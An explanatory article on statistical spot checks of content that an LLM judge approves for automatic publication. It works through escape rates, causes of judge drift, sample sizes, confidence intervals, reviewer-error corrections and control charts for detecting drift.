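# Random checks of automatically published content and drift in LLM judges

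## How automatic approval and spot checks work

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or passes another system's output against given criteria. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes the simplest form, in which the model receives one or two pieces of text and an instruction about what to decide, then returns a label from a small fixed set. Much of the research on such judges concerns comparing language models with one another. Judges can also decide what gets published, where a wrong label matters more because the text may appear without anyone looking at it again.

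An approval gate is the rule for publishing or holding back content based on the judge's grade. It can be a threshold (publish at 4 out of 5 or better) or a checklist (publish if every criterion passes). *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checklist gate at Netflix, which generates short messages explaining why it recommends a title. In its experiments, Netflix produced hundreds of thousands of distinct messages a week, too many for people to read. If a message passes every criterion, it goes live. If it fails one, the generator receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times, before the system drops the message. More than 75% of the messages got through.

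When the judge approves a bad item, the logs record it like any other approval, so they don't show how often this happens. To estimate that, reviewers do spot checks, each of which is a review of an item drawn at random from those the gate approved. The sampling rate is the share of approved items that they check.

### A worked example

Suppose a publisher receives 20,000 items a week, and 10% of them, or 2,000, are bad by the standard of its own reviewers. The judge rejects 1,800 of the bad items, a catch rate of 90%. Papers also call this rate specificity, fail-recall, true negative rate or recall, depending on which class they count as positive. The judge passes 95% of the 18,000 good items, or 17,100. The gate therefore publishes 17,300 items, 200 of them bad. The escape rate, which is the share of published items that are bad, is 200 out of 17,300, or 1.16%.

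The two rates have different denominators. The catch rate is a share of all the bad items that arrive, the escape rate a share of everything published, and a judge that misses one bad item in ten does not fill a tenth of the site with bad items. Write b for the bad share of arrivals, c for the catch rate and p for the share of good items that the judge passes. Then:

approval share = (1 − b) × p + b × (1 − c)

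escape rate = b × (1 − c) ÷ approval share

A catch rate of 90% may be optimistic. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same formula for the approval share, tested 14 language models as judges of model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the generating models. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best catch rate, 53.5%, but also passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

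Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passes 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, while a gate that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. With the same 96% and 25% rates, the invented publisher's gate would have an escape rate of 8%, compared with 10% with no gate. Jain and colleagues studied one kind of task, used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and left other domains to future work, so the 25% catch rate can't be assumed to hold for product descriptions or news summaries. The gap between the two rates is still a good reason to measure the catch rate directly instead of inferring it from overall accuracy.

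### From the random draw to a decision

After approval, software randomly selects from the week's published items, giving each the same chance. At a sampling rate of 2%, the publisher's reviewers get 346 of the 17,300 items. Checking reader complaints or items that barely cleared the threshold is useful for finding bad items, but those items aren't representative, so they can't be used to calculate the escape rate. Because the sample is drawn after the verdict, the generator and the judge process sampled items the same way as all others.

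A reviewer then grades the item against the written criteria without seeing the judge's grade or reasons, which could sway the reviewer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Those who saw suggestions mostly accepted them, and the distribution of labels shifted. When the model was then scored against labels that people had made with its help, its measured performance rose significantly. In a spot check, the same effect would lead reviewers to approve what the judge had passed, and the measured escape rate would be too low. The themes were subjective and annotators often disagreed about them, so the effect is plausibly weaker where errors are clear-cut.

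Blind review may take longer. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that two annotators took about 50% longer without the model's labels, with only slightly lower agreement, and the team went back to showing the labels. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved no time, so the size of any delay is uncertain. Other teams have blinded their reviewers more strictly. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), annotators saw neither the judge's label and rationale nor the name of the model that wrote the text. Even with labels hidden, reviewers who receive only approved items know the judge's verdict on each one. Mixing in some rejected items prevents this.

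The reviewer records a verdict and, if the item is bad, the reason. The record should also include the judge's model version and prompt version, the date, and the kind of item. Without these details, nobody can match a rise in bad items to whatever changed that week.

If a sampled item is bad, the publisher corrects or withdraws it. But at a sampling rate of 2%, reviewers would find only about 4 of the 200 bad items in an ordinary week, and the other 196 would stay in circulation. The check is useful almost entirely for estimating how much of the whole week's output is bad.

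Finally, the publisher decides whether to leave the judge alone, hold back more items until the cause is clear, return to an earlier prompt or model, or rewrite the criteria. At Netflix, if the judge's agreement with human raters falls below a set band, this triggers a revision of its criteria. A person must approve the new criteria before they go live, and the old ones stay available in case the team needs to return to them.

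### One escape rate, two explanations

Suppose the catch rate of the publisher's judge falls from 90% to 70%. Then 600 of the 17,700 items published each week are bad, an escape rate of 3.39%.

Suppose instead that the judge doesn't change, but the share of incoming items that are bad rises from 10% to 25%. The judge still catches 90% of the 5,000 bad items and passes the other 500, along with 14,250 of the 15,000 good ones. The gate publishes 14,750 items, and the escape rate is again 3.39%.

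| Week | Bad items arriving | Catch rate | Published | Bad among them | Escape rate | Approval share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,000 | 90% | 17,300 | 200 | 1.16% | 86.5% |
| Weaker judge | 2,000 | 70% | 17,700 | 600 | 3.39% | 88.5% |
| Worse arrivals | 5,000 | 90% | 14,750 | 500 | 3.39% | 73.75% |

The match is exact; both fractions reduce to 2 in 59. Odds make the reason visible:

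escape odds = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − c) ÷ p

The odds that a published item is bad equal the odds that an arriving item is bad, multiplied by the share of bad items that pass and divided by the share of good items that pass. If the judge's catch rate falls from 90% to 70%, the odds for published items triple, because the share of bad items that pass rises from 10% to 30%. They also triple if the share of bad items among arrivals rises from 10% to 25%, because the odds among arrivals rise from 1:9 to 1:3. Reviewers who check only published items find the same proportion of bad ones in both cases, however many they check. The judge needs repair in the first case, but in the second it works as well as before and the problem lies with the source of the items.

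The approval share helps distinguish judge drift from a decline in item quality, and it needs no extra measurement because the system already counts what it publishes. A judge that misses more bad items approves more in total, so the share rises from 86.5% to 88.5%. When worse items arrive, an unchanged judge rejects more of them and the share drops to 73.75%. Kong and colleagues use a similar signal. They attribute a sustained fall in the share of messages that pass on the first attempt to a fault in the generator, not to judge drift.

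That reading assumes that the judge treats good items as it did before. If the publisher's judge started passing only 80% of good items, the approval share would fall to 73% with no change in what arrives. The escape rate would then be 1.37%, compared with 3.39% in a flood of bad items, so the two figures together would still distinguish the cases. Mixed changes are harder to identify. If the bad share rises slightly, to 12%, and the catch rate falls to 76%, the gate publishes 17,296 items, 576 of them bad. The escape rate nearly triples, to 3.33%, but the approval share is 86.5%, the same as in an ordinary week.

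Spot checks and the publication count give two figures, which in general are not enough to determine the three unknowns b, c and p. Further information has to come from another source, such as an anchor set, which is a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge regrades at intervals. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that incoming content cannot alter those items, so a change in their scores points to the judge.

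### Four causes of drift

Judge drift is a change over time, from any cause, in how well the judge's verdicts agree with the human standard. Four causes account for most of the drift described in the literature.

A new model version is the most obvious cause of drift. The publisher may choose it, or the provider may change the service behind the same name without notice. A newer judge is not necessarily stricter or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions from three open-weight model families scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a specially constructed set but showed no clear shift on the wider pool. The newer Mistral-Small gave 93% of the pool the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. With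 a fixed threshold, a judge like that would publish nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on whether that score met the threshold. The model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so a manager who read only the justifications might not have noticed the change.

Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar changes in essay scoring. Judges' severity shifted in all five version changes it examined, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. All the models ran on one hosting platform, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the software serving it, but a publisher who rents a judge is also exposed to changes in both. Newer versions don't reliably judge better, either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found steady gains in some model families and large swings in others. *When the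 Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain between adjacent releases of MiniMax, a family of models.

Editing the prompt can have a similar effect even when the model stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions that differed only in wording, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated each instruction unchanged so they could subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency. After that adjustment, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions of fact and by 18.1 points on a five-point rating of coherence. When they only distinguished ratings of four or above from lower ones, which is closer to what a gate does, the 18.1-point effect shrank by more than half. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that changing the template reversed the majority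 verdict in 5 of 20 cases, though that test used only ten questions and two judges. These experiments measure whether verdicts change, not whether they get worse. A real edit usually has a purpose and may well achieve it, but Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that a prompt revision which corrects known failures can introduce new errors on cases the judge used to handle well.

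Content shift is a change in the items that reach the judge while the judge itself stays the same. Kleinkop and colleagues define judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human policy when the stream of cases changes. In the worked example, only the number of bad items increased, and the judge caught the same share of them. A shift can also bring unfamiliar kinds of bad items, and then the catch rate falls even though the model and prompt are unchanged. Netflix expects this kind of problem from new categories and seasonal titles, and its team checks the judge's agreement on newly added titles separately.

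The human standard can change too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners built automatic checks for a language model that extracted names of entities from tweets. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. As one participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some added criteria when they saw a kind of error they had not thought of, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants first marked an output as bad if any extracted entity was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of them were.

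The study was small, and participants changed their criteria within single sessions, while they were still setting up their checks. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. At Netflix, which has a judge in deployment, experts revise the raters' guidelines when the same questionable pattern keeps turning up in weekly reviews, then re-tune the judge to match.

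A stricter guideline for reviewers could again raise the invented publisher's measured escape rate to an alarming 3.39%, even if the judge, the prompt and the arrivals stayed the same. This would happen if reviewers began to count another 386 of the 17,300 published items as bad. The approval share would stay at 86.5%. One way to check whether the reviewers have changed is to have them regrade some old items under the current guideline.

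### Good items that never appear

Spot checks of approved items give no information about good items that the judge wrongly rejected. In an ordinary week the publisher's gate holds back 2,700 items, 900 of them good. With the fussier judge, which passes only 80% of good items, the gate holds back 3,600 good items. The escape rate rises only from 1.16% to 1.37%, so a team that watched only that figure would see little reason to act.

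How much wrongful rejections matter depends on the use. Kong and colleagues accept them fairly readily, because a rejected message is only revised or dropped, while a bad message that passes reaches members. When they tune the judge, they weight the catch rate three times as heavily as the share of good messages that pass. A publisher that rejects work by outside contributors would have reason to choose different weights.

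For the same reason, reviewers can't calculate the catch rate from published items alone. They can estimate that about 200 bad items got through, but not whether the judge stopped 1,800 others or 180. To find out, they also need to review a sample of the 2,700 held-back items. If two-thirds of that sample is bad, the judge stopped about 1,800 of 2,000 bad items, a catch rate of 90%. Netflix's weekly sample of about 300 messages includes some that passed at once, some that passed after revision, and some that the system dropped.

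## What a random sample shows and how large it must be

Netflix's weekly sample is tiny compared with its output, but the precision of a random sample depends on how many items reviewers check and hardly at all on their share of the total.

The standard error measures how far the rate in a sample typically lies from the true rate. If reviewers check n items drawn at random from N published ones, and e is the escape rate, then:

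standard error = √[ e × (1 − e) ÷ n × (1 − n ÷ N) ]

The size of the output, N, appears only in the last factor, the finite-population correction, which stays close to 1 unless reviewers check a large share of the output. At an escape rate of 1.16%, checking 346 of the publisher's 17,300 items gives a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. Checking 346 of 1.73 million items would also give 0.57 points. Checking 346 of 1,730 items, a fifth of the total, would give 0.51 points.

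Leaving out the correction and solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a chosen precision:

n = e × (1 − e) ÷ (standard error)²

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compare other ways of auditing model outputs against this figure. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so the publisher needs 439 checks to estimate an escape rate near 1.16% to within one percentage point. Halving that margin takes four times as many checks, or 1,756. A small publisher can divide the number of checks, n, by 1 + n ÷ N, where N is the total number of items being sampled from. With 500 items a week, that lowers the 439 checks to 234.

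The formula requires a guess at the rate the sample is meant to measure. A planner with no estimate can assume 50%, the rate at which samples vary most. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) reports a human audit of 1,000 of the 19,405 records that an automated pipeline had labelled, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points even at 50%. That margin is fine for a rate of 40% but of little use to a publisher whose ordinary escape rate is 1.16%.

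### Finding no bad items, or only a few

The chance that n checks turn up at least one bad item is:

1 − (1 − e)^n

At an escape rate of 1.16%, 60 checks have a 50% chance of finding at least one bad item, 258 checks a 95% chance and 346 checks a 98% chance. A sample of 346 will therefore include a bad item in nearly every ordinary week, so the number of bad items found matters, but finding one is no cause for alarm.

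If reviewers find no bad items in a sample of n, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the escape rate e. The limit is very nearly 3 ÷ n, which comes from solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05. Any higher escape rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. So 300 checks without a bad item put the escape rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 86 puts it only below about 3.5%, so it can't rule out the 3.39% rate that results when the judge's catch rate falls to 70%.

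For counts above zero, the textbook interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the sample rate. With one bad item in 86 it goes from −1.1% to 3.4%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval works better with small counts. It keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the sample rate, but calculates the standard error from the candidate instead of from the sample. With r as the sample rate and z as 1.96, its two ends are:

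[ r + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √( r × (1 − r) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

One bad item in 86 gives an interval from 0.2% to 6.3%. Four in 346 give 0.5% to 2.9%.

The same arithmetic applies to catch rates. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic gate of a food-ordering assistant with human review of the same conversations. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%, with a Wilson interval from 6.3% to 54.7%. In a larger batch, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. The upper limit on its catch rate there is 13% by the rule of three and 14.3% by the Wilson interval. The Wilson limit is higher mainly because it divides the 5% risk of error between the two ends of the interval.

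These methods rely on approximations, and guarantees that hold for any error rate require far more checks. Choi and colleagues give one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence, it requires 18,444 checks, more than the publisher's weekly output. The number is this high because the guarantee must also cover error rates near 50%, even though the publisher's own rate is near 1%.

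Standard confidence intervals assume that the number of checks was fixed in advance. A team that looks at the result every day and stops when it likes the answer can no longer claim the stated confidence. Confidence sequences are intervals that stay valid however often anyone looks. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested them on 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, aiming for a margin of two points at 95.5% confidence. An existing confidence sequence needed a median of 4,021 expert reviews. Their own method needed 603, because it used earlier reviews to predict where errors would be and sent experts there more often. A standard interval with a fixed sample size needed 1,481, and that calculation assumed the true variance was known.

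### Sampling rates in the worked example

The table shows Wilson intervals for an ordinary week of 17,300 items, assuming reviewers find exactly the expected number of bad items. The "after the drop" column uses the week in which the judge's catch rate has fallen from 90% to 70%, so the gate publishes 600 bad items instead of 200.

| Sampling rate | Checks a week | Bad items expected, ordinary week | Bad items expected, after the drop | 95% interval, ordinary week | Width |
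|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86 | 1 | 3 | 0.2% to 6.3% | 6.1 points |
| 1% | 173 | 2 | 6 | 0.3% to 4.1% | 3.8 points |
| 2% | 346 | 4 | 12 | 0.5% to 2.9% | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 865 | 10 | 30 | 0.6% to 2.1% | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 1,730 | 20 | 60 | 0.7% to 1.8% | 1.0 point |

With a 0.5% sample, reviewers can learn almost nothing about the judge from a single week. They would find exactly two bad items in about 18% of ordinary weeks and about 23% of weeks after the drop, so a count of two is consistent with either. With a 2% sample, they would expect 4 bad items in an ordinary week and 12 in a week after the drop. Those counts are much easier to tell apart, though the interval for a week after the drop (1.9% to 5.8%) still overlaps the interval for an ordinary week. With a 5% sample, the two intervals no longer overlap.

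Extra checks narrow the interval most when the sample is small. Raising the share of items checked from 0.5% to 2% takes 260 more checks and narrows the interval by 3.6 points, while raising it from 5% to 10% takes 865 more and narrows the interval by half a point. Whether that half point is worth the money depends on what a bad item costs. How many bad items should trigger an alarm is a separate decision.

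### A percentage or a fixed number

Teams often set the sampling rate as a percentage, which gives very different precision to publishers of different sizes. At 2%, a publisher with 500 items a week checks 10 of them. If its escape rate rose to 3.39%, it would have a 29% chance of finding even one bad item in a week. A publisher with a million items a week would check 20,000 and get a standard error of 0.07 points, which is more precise than most decisions require.

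With a fixed 346 checks, the large publisher gets the same 0.57 points as the one in the worked example, but the small publisher would have to read 69% of its output. The small publisher could instead combine its 10 checks a week, but it would need 35 weeks to reach 346. By then, a judge that changed in the second week would have been passing bad items for eight months.

Changes in volume cause a similar problem. If the publisher's output falls to 5,000 items over a holiday, a 2% rate yields only 100 checks, and the standard error rises from 0.57 to 1.06 points. If a promotion pushes output to 60,000, reviewers used to 346 checks must do 1,200 and may rush or fall behind. Checking a fixed number of items keeps the workload and the precision steady.

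One advantage of checking a percentage is that a team can add weeks together without adjustment, because every item has the same chance of being checked whichever week it appears in. With a fixed number, items from busy weeks have a smaller chance. Say reviewers check 346 items in each of two weeks. They find 4 bad items in the first week, when output was 5,000, and 12 in the second, when it was 60,000. Adding the counts gives 16 in 692, or 2.3%. Weighting each week's rate by its output gives 3.3%, because most of the output came from the worse week.

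A fixed minimum number of checks seems the better default, with more added where they have a purpose. A large publisher, for example, may want a separate escape rate for each of ten languages. An overall sample of 346 may contain only a handful of items in a particular language, so the publisher would need a few hundred checks for each.

### Checking some items more often than others

In stratified sampling, a team divides its output into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. This becomes risk-weighted sampling when the team checks the groups it considers riskiest at higher rates. The team then needs to reweight the results before using them to describe the output as a whole.

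Take a week in which 1,730 of the 17,300 published items are of a new type. Reviewers check those at 5% and find 6 bad items in 86. They check the other 15,570 at 0.5% and find 1 bad item in 78. Adding the counts gives 7 in 164, or 4.3%. But new items make up 10% of the output and 52% of the sample, so that figure mostly describes the new items. The correct calculation scales each rate up to its own group:

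(6 ÷ 86 × 1,730 + 1 ÷ 78 × 15,570) ÷ 17,300 = 1.85%

An equivalent method weights each checked item by the number of published items it represents, about 20 for a new item and 200 for any other. If a team omits the weights, its measured escape rate will jump in the week it starts checking a larger share of new items, and the team may wrongly attribute the jump to the judge.

The weighted figure depends heavily on the single bad item found in the lightly checked group, which accounts for 200 of the estimated 320 bad items. If reviewers had found none there, the estimate would be 0.7%, and if they had found two, it would be 3.0%. If the sample rates are the true rates, this design has a standard error of 1.18 percentage points, compared with 1.05 for 164 checks spread evenly at random. Checking new items heavily tells us more about those items, but here it makes the overall estimate less precise.

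Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall figure. It distributes checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which is √[e × (1 − e)] for a group with escape rate e. Here that is about 33 checks of new items and 131 of the rest, with a standard error of 0.99 points. The sampling rate for new items would then be a little over twice the rate for the others, instead of ten times.

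Choi and colleagues measured how much the allocation of checks matters. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated an audit of 200 answers 5,000 times. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points with the same number of checks in every group, 2.46 with checks in proportion to group size, and 2.41 with the ideal Neyman allocation. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Stratification therefore reduced the error slightly under proportional or Neyman allocation, but increased it considerably under equal allocation. Proportional allocation was nearly as good as the ideal and doesn't require knowing the error rates.

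Reweighting also works when items have different chances of selection, as long as the team knows each item's chance and none is zero. Each item's weight is one divided by its chance. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) notes that very small chances produce very large weights, so its experiments divide by the sum of the weights actually drawn, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Some audits choose cases by judgement, so their cases have no known chance of selection. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of AI research work and question the people responsible for them. This may well expose poor understanding and encourage people to prepare, but the share who fail could not be used to estimate the failure rate across the laboratory.

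### Why the judge's doubts are a poor guide

Many judges output a score or a level of confidence. If all the checks go to items with borderline scores or low confidence, reweighting can't make the sample representative, because an item that the judge passed with full confidence has no chance of selection.

Suppose reviewers read the 1,730 items about which the judge was least sure and find 100 bad ones. At least 0.6% of the output is then bad. The other 15,570 items remain unexamined, so the escape rate could in principle be anything up to 91%. Choi and colleagues set out these limits in general form. A more realistic danger is that a new version of the judge passes, with high confidence, some kind of error that the old version caught. The reviewers' queue would look the same or even shrink while the escape rate rose.

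Language models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Choi and colleagues examined eight models on a test with images, and all were overconfident on average. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, stated confidence 10 points above its accuracy, and the worst gap was nearly 60 points. These models were answering questions, not judging texts for approval, so the figures show only that confidence needs testing before anyone relies on it. Confidence doesn't have to be accurate if it is used only to form groups, because random checks within each group supply the error rates. Lin and colleagues reserve part of the sampling probability for a plain random draw over all remaining items, so that every one of them can still be selected. This safeguard is practical for risk-weighted checks in general.

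### When reviewers make mistakes

All of these calculations treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth. If reviewers catch 90% of bad items and wrongly flag 1% of good ones, then at a true escape rate of 1.16% they will report:

1.16% × 90% + 98.84% × 1% = 2.03%

Nearly half of the flagged items are good. Good items outnumber bad ones by 85 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about as many flags as correctly flagging every bad item.

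These mistakes also hide part of any change. When the true rate almost triples to 3.39%, the reported rate only doubles, to 4.02%. Slightly stricter reviewing also has a large effect. If reviewers wrongly flagged 2% of good items instead of 1%, the reported rate would rise from 2.03% to 3.02%.

In difficult material, the more common problem is probably that reviewers miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 conversations separately, without seeing the judge's output. One flagged 15 as defective and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. If the eight shared flags were also correct, the sample held 15 real defects and the second annotator found at most 9 of them, or 60%. The conversations were long, and a defect could depend on something said several turns earlier, so short product descriptions should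 be easier to review.

At a 2% sampling rate, reviewers flag about 7 items a week, so a second person can check all of them for false flags. Finding missed items takes more work, because someone has to reread some of the other 339.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a team knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct for them. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let a be the reported rate, s the share of bad items that reviewers catch, and f the share of good items that they wrongly flag. The reported rate combines correct and false flags:

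a = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Collecting the terms in e gives a − f = e × (s − f), and therefore:

e = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

With the figures above, (2.03% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives back 1.16%.

The difficulty is that s and f are themselves estimates. A team can obtain them by mixing items with settled verdicts into the reviewers' work, but only so many. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. With B bad and G good items in the test of the reviewers, it is approximately:

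[ a × (1 − a) ÷ n + e² × s × (1 − s) ÷ B + (1 − e)² × f × (1 − f) ÷ G ] ÷ (s − f)²

When bad items are rare, e² is tiny, so errors in s hardly affect the corrected rate, but errors in f affect it a great deal. With 346 checks and a test on 300 good items and 50 bad ones, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.07 percentage points, almost twice the 0.57 that perfect reviewers would give. If the reviewers wrongly flagged 3 of the 300 good items, for example, the Wilson interval for f runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. The corrected escape rate is 1.9% at the lower end of that interval and negative at the upper end.

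The correction is therefore unstable when the reported rate is close to the false-flag rate, because the numerator is then a small difference between two uncertain numbers. It is also unstable when s and f are close, because dividing by s − f then magnifies every error. In that case, the reviewer or judge can barely tell bad items from good ones. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) proposes reporting s − f, known as Youden's J, before anyone relies on a corrected figure. Fiedler also cites a 2003 epidemiology analysis by Greiner, who found that the correction can leave an estimate further from the truth on average than no correction.

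Zhang and colleagues' gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although people had confirmed 23 defects in them. When the reported rate is zero, the formula returns zero or less whatever the true rate is, so it could not correct the gate's result.

### Using the judge's own verdicts

The same formula can correct for a judge's errors instead of a reviewer's, which is how recent work on language models mostly uses it. In an ordinary week the publisher's judge rejects 2,700 of 20,000 arriving items, or 13.5%. It catches 90% of bad items and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, so the true share of bad items is (13.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 10%. The judge already grades every item, so people need to label only enough items to estimate its two error rates.

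Whether this saves work depends on how accurate the judge is. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise answer than the same number of human labels used directly. For the publisher's judge, their result implies a saving of about 20% of the labels. Correcting a judge that catches 25% of bad items and passes 96% of good ones, like many that Jain and colleagues tested, would take about 13 times as many human labels as checking items directly.

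Real judges have mostly failed to meet that condition. None of the seven that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model with a judge on text questions and found only 6 in which the judge could save human labels, even ignoring the cost of running the judge. They found none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time but would still have required four times as many labels as direct checking. As in Jain and colleagues' tests, overall accuracy was a poor guide to a judge's usefulness because most of the answers were right.

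Other estimators lose less precision when the judge is poor. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, takes the judge's average over all items and subtracts its average error on the items that people have labelled. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

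Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with people labelling 10% of the items. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. But the labelled items came to only 41 to 49 votes, and a plain interval from those alone would be roughly 23 to 26 points wide. The judges' extra verdicts seem to have added nothing, probably because the judges were weak.

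*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit, with a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that it is. The test adjusts the limit for the judge's error rates, then makes it stricter to allow for uncertainty in those rates. With a good judge, it certifies sound systems more often than a test that uses only the human labels. It always does worse than an ideal version that uses the judge's exact error rates, and in the experiments the gap was large. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may not hold when failures are rare or the labelled set is very small. For the publisher, even 100 labelled arrivals would include only about 10 bad items. If the judge caught 9 of them, the Wilson interval for its catch rate would run from 60% to 98%, which includes both the healthy 90% and the 70% after the drop.

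None of these methods improves a spot check of published items if they use only the judge's pass-or-fail verdict. Every published item passed, so the verdict is the same for good and bad items. A finer score might help if items the judge rated 4 are bad more often than those it rated 5. A second judge's verdict might also help.

Corrections can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the share of bad items changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI becomes biased if the share of bad items differs between the labelled items and the items it is estimating. Even a change of generator can invalidate the Rogan–Gladen correction, because it can change the judge's error rates. Fiedler found that Mistral Large, used as a judge, had a Youden's J of 0.38 on biology answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another.

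Correcting for the judge's mistakes with old error rates fails when the judge drifts. If the catch rate of the publisher's judge falls to 70%, the judge rejects 2,300 of the 20,000 arrivals, or 11.5%. A team still using the old error rates would calculate that only 7.6% of arrivals are bad, and from that an escape rate of 0.86%. It would report that the escape rate fell from 1.16% to 0.86% in the week that the true rate rose to 3.39%. PPI avoids this error if people label a fresh random sample of arrivals every week, because the correction is then based on the judge's errors that week.

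## Deciding when a change in the results is drift

The number of bad items in a weekly sample varies even when nothing has changed. The publisher's reviewers check 173 items a week, a 1% sample, and expect two bad ones in an ordinary week, but they find five or more in about 5.2% of ordinary weeks. A team that treats five or more as a sign of drift is therefore running a test with roughly the customary 5% false positive rate.

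That rate is tolerable for a single test, but the publisher repeats the test every week. If nothing changes over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.052)^52, or 94%. On average, a false alarm comes every 19 weeks.

Teams that keep a running total and test it again after each new result have the same problem. The risk grows more slowly, because successive totals share most of their data, but it keeps growing. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which the feature under test had no effect on people's choices. They tested the accumulated data 241 times, once for every ten new respondents. A conventional 5% test wrongly found an effect at some point in about 35% of the simulations. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that with most standard tests, anyone who keeps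 collecting data and testing will eventually get a false positive. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) makes the same point about A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a product and check the results as they arrive. *Who Drifted* found the same problem with judges, where a rolling test repeated after every item raised false alarms on 75% of streams without drift.

The p-chart, CUSUM and e-processes all limit false alarms when results are checked repeatedly. An alarm from any of them means the escape rate has probably risen, but it does not show that the judge caused the rise.

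### The p-chart

Walter Shewhart devised the p-chart for factories that inspect a sample of each batch. The team plots the share of bad items in each week's sample and raises an alarm when it goes above a limit three standard errors over the ordinary rate. With e as the ordinary escape rate and n as the number of checks:

upper limit = e + 3 × √[ e × (1 − e) ÷ n ]

With 173 checks and an ordinary rate of 1.16%, the limit is 3.59%, or 6.2 bad items, so seven bad items trigger an alarm. If the number of checks varies, the team recalculates the limit each week.

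The table shows how the chart performs when the judge's catch rate falls from 90% to 70% and the escape rate rises to 3.39%. The figures hold if the number of checks stays fixed and the change happens at the start of a week.

| Checks a week | Bad items that raise an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm in each week after the drop | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 4 | 56 weeks | 33% | 3.0 weeks |
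| 173 | 7 | 235 weeks | 37% | 2.7 weeks |
| 346 | 10 | 129 weeks | 74% | 1.4 weeks |
| 865 | 20 | 306 weeks | 97% | 1.0 week |

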